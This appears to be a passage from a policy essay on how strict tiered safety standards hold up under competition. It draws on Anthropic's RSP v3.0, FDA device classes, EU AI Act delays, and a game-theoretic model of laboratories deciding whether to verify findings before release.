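*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the policy organisation GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still favours honesty about constraints over promises that companies would break. That seems reasonable, since no one can rely on a strict tier that companies don't apply. But even an honest promise offers little protection if it depends on rivals joining in and one of them never does.

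### Fifty years of device classes

The three US device classes date from 1976 and are still in force, although manufacturers compete fiercely. The game suggests two reasons. A manufacturer can't beat its rivals by skipping premarket approval, because it can't legally sell the device without approval and they have to wait too. The strictest route also covers only about 2% of submissions, so most manufacturers have little reason to campaign against it.

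The FDA's device classes have been more stable than the strictness of the checks applied to them. For more than thirty years, the FDA let some Class III devices use a lighter route. In January 2026 it also reduced the checks on some software without removing any class, by revising its guidance on software that helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment. Software that gave one recommendation, rather than a list of options, had generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules for some of this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation.

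The EU has delayed AI Act duties for medical devices and some other products by a year, the National Law Review notes. The July amendments also require the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product laws already offer equivalent protection and can replace particular AI Act duties. Makers of device software could then skip some requirements with, in principle, no loss of safety. The EU has not yet exempted devices as fully as it exempted machinery, although the Commission has proposed something similar.

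Both sets of changes show that when regulators relax an old tiered regime, they tend to keep the classes and adjust which products have to meet their requirements, and when. Neither set is clear evidence of a race to the bottom, because there are good reasons to relax the rules. Software changes quickly, much of it poses little risk, and two overlapping sets of rules can waste effort better spent on checking.

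### What keeps a strict tier in place

A shared gatekeeper changes the incentives most directly. If nobody can sell or publish a finding before it passes the check, A and B both wait and each gets $470,000. In its policy, Anthropic favours a version of this for AI, in which third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes legislation requiring risk assessments and outside testing. An established company may gain from rules that newcomers struggle to meet, but that doesn't make common rules less effective at stopping a race.

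Tiered standards hold under competition only if the gatekeeper covers all the serious competitors. If one laboratory must wait for verification and a foreign rival need not, the laboratory will ask its own government for relief, which shifts the pressure from laboratories to lawmakers. Scientific publishing has an even larger gap, because a laboratory that dislikes a journal's rules can post its paper online the same day.

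Journals and databases could reduce the pressure by separating credit from release. They could record when a laboratory submitted a complete finding, with its data and code, and treat that as the date of discovery if the finding later passed. The laboratory would then lose no scientific credit during a six-week check. The date should lapse if the finding fails, or laboratories would submit guesses to reserve a place. This would not help a company that loses sales during those six weeks.

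Liability helps when it is large enough. If an error cost the laboratory $10 million instead of $1 million, checking would be the better choice for A whatever B did. For a finding with a $12 million prize, however, the laboratory's own loss from an error would have to exceed about $60 million. Few laboratories could pay that, so liability is likely to be weakest in the most valuable races.

Buyers can have the same effect by paying less for unchecked findings. In the original game, a discount of more than 36% would make checking the better choice whatever the rival did. Between about 26% and 36%, each laboratory would check only if it expected the other to check. In that range, public and believable commitments to check matter a great deal, because two laboratories that don't trust each other will both skip it.

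Recruits may exert similar pressure. Amodei says he asked people who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and claims those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, and it covers practices outsiders can see. If a skipped check appeared only in a laboratory's private records, buyers would not discount the finding and recruits would not complain, which is another reason to publish which checks each finding has passed.

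Funders could also pay some groups to be reliable rather than first. The structural-genomics groups published about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories, and the quality of their work fell less for important proteins. Funders could commission such groups to run the strict checks on top-tier findings, as long as the groups did not compete with the claimants.

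Faster checks would help in every case. In the example where finishing dates could be a year apart, if the wait were cut from six weeks to one, the chance of losing first place because of the check would fall from about 6% to 1%. The average cost of the delay would fall from $23,000 to less than $4,000, and both laboratories would have a reason to check voluntarily. A regime could keep a few reviewers free for top-tier findings in close races, even if routine findings then waited longer.
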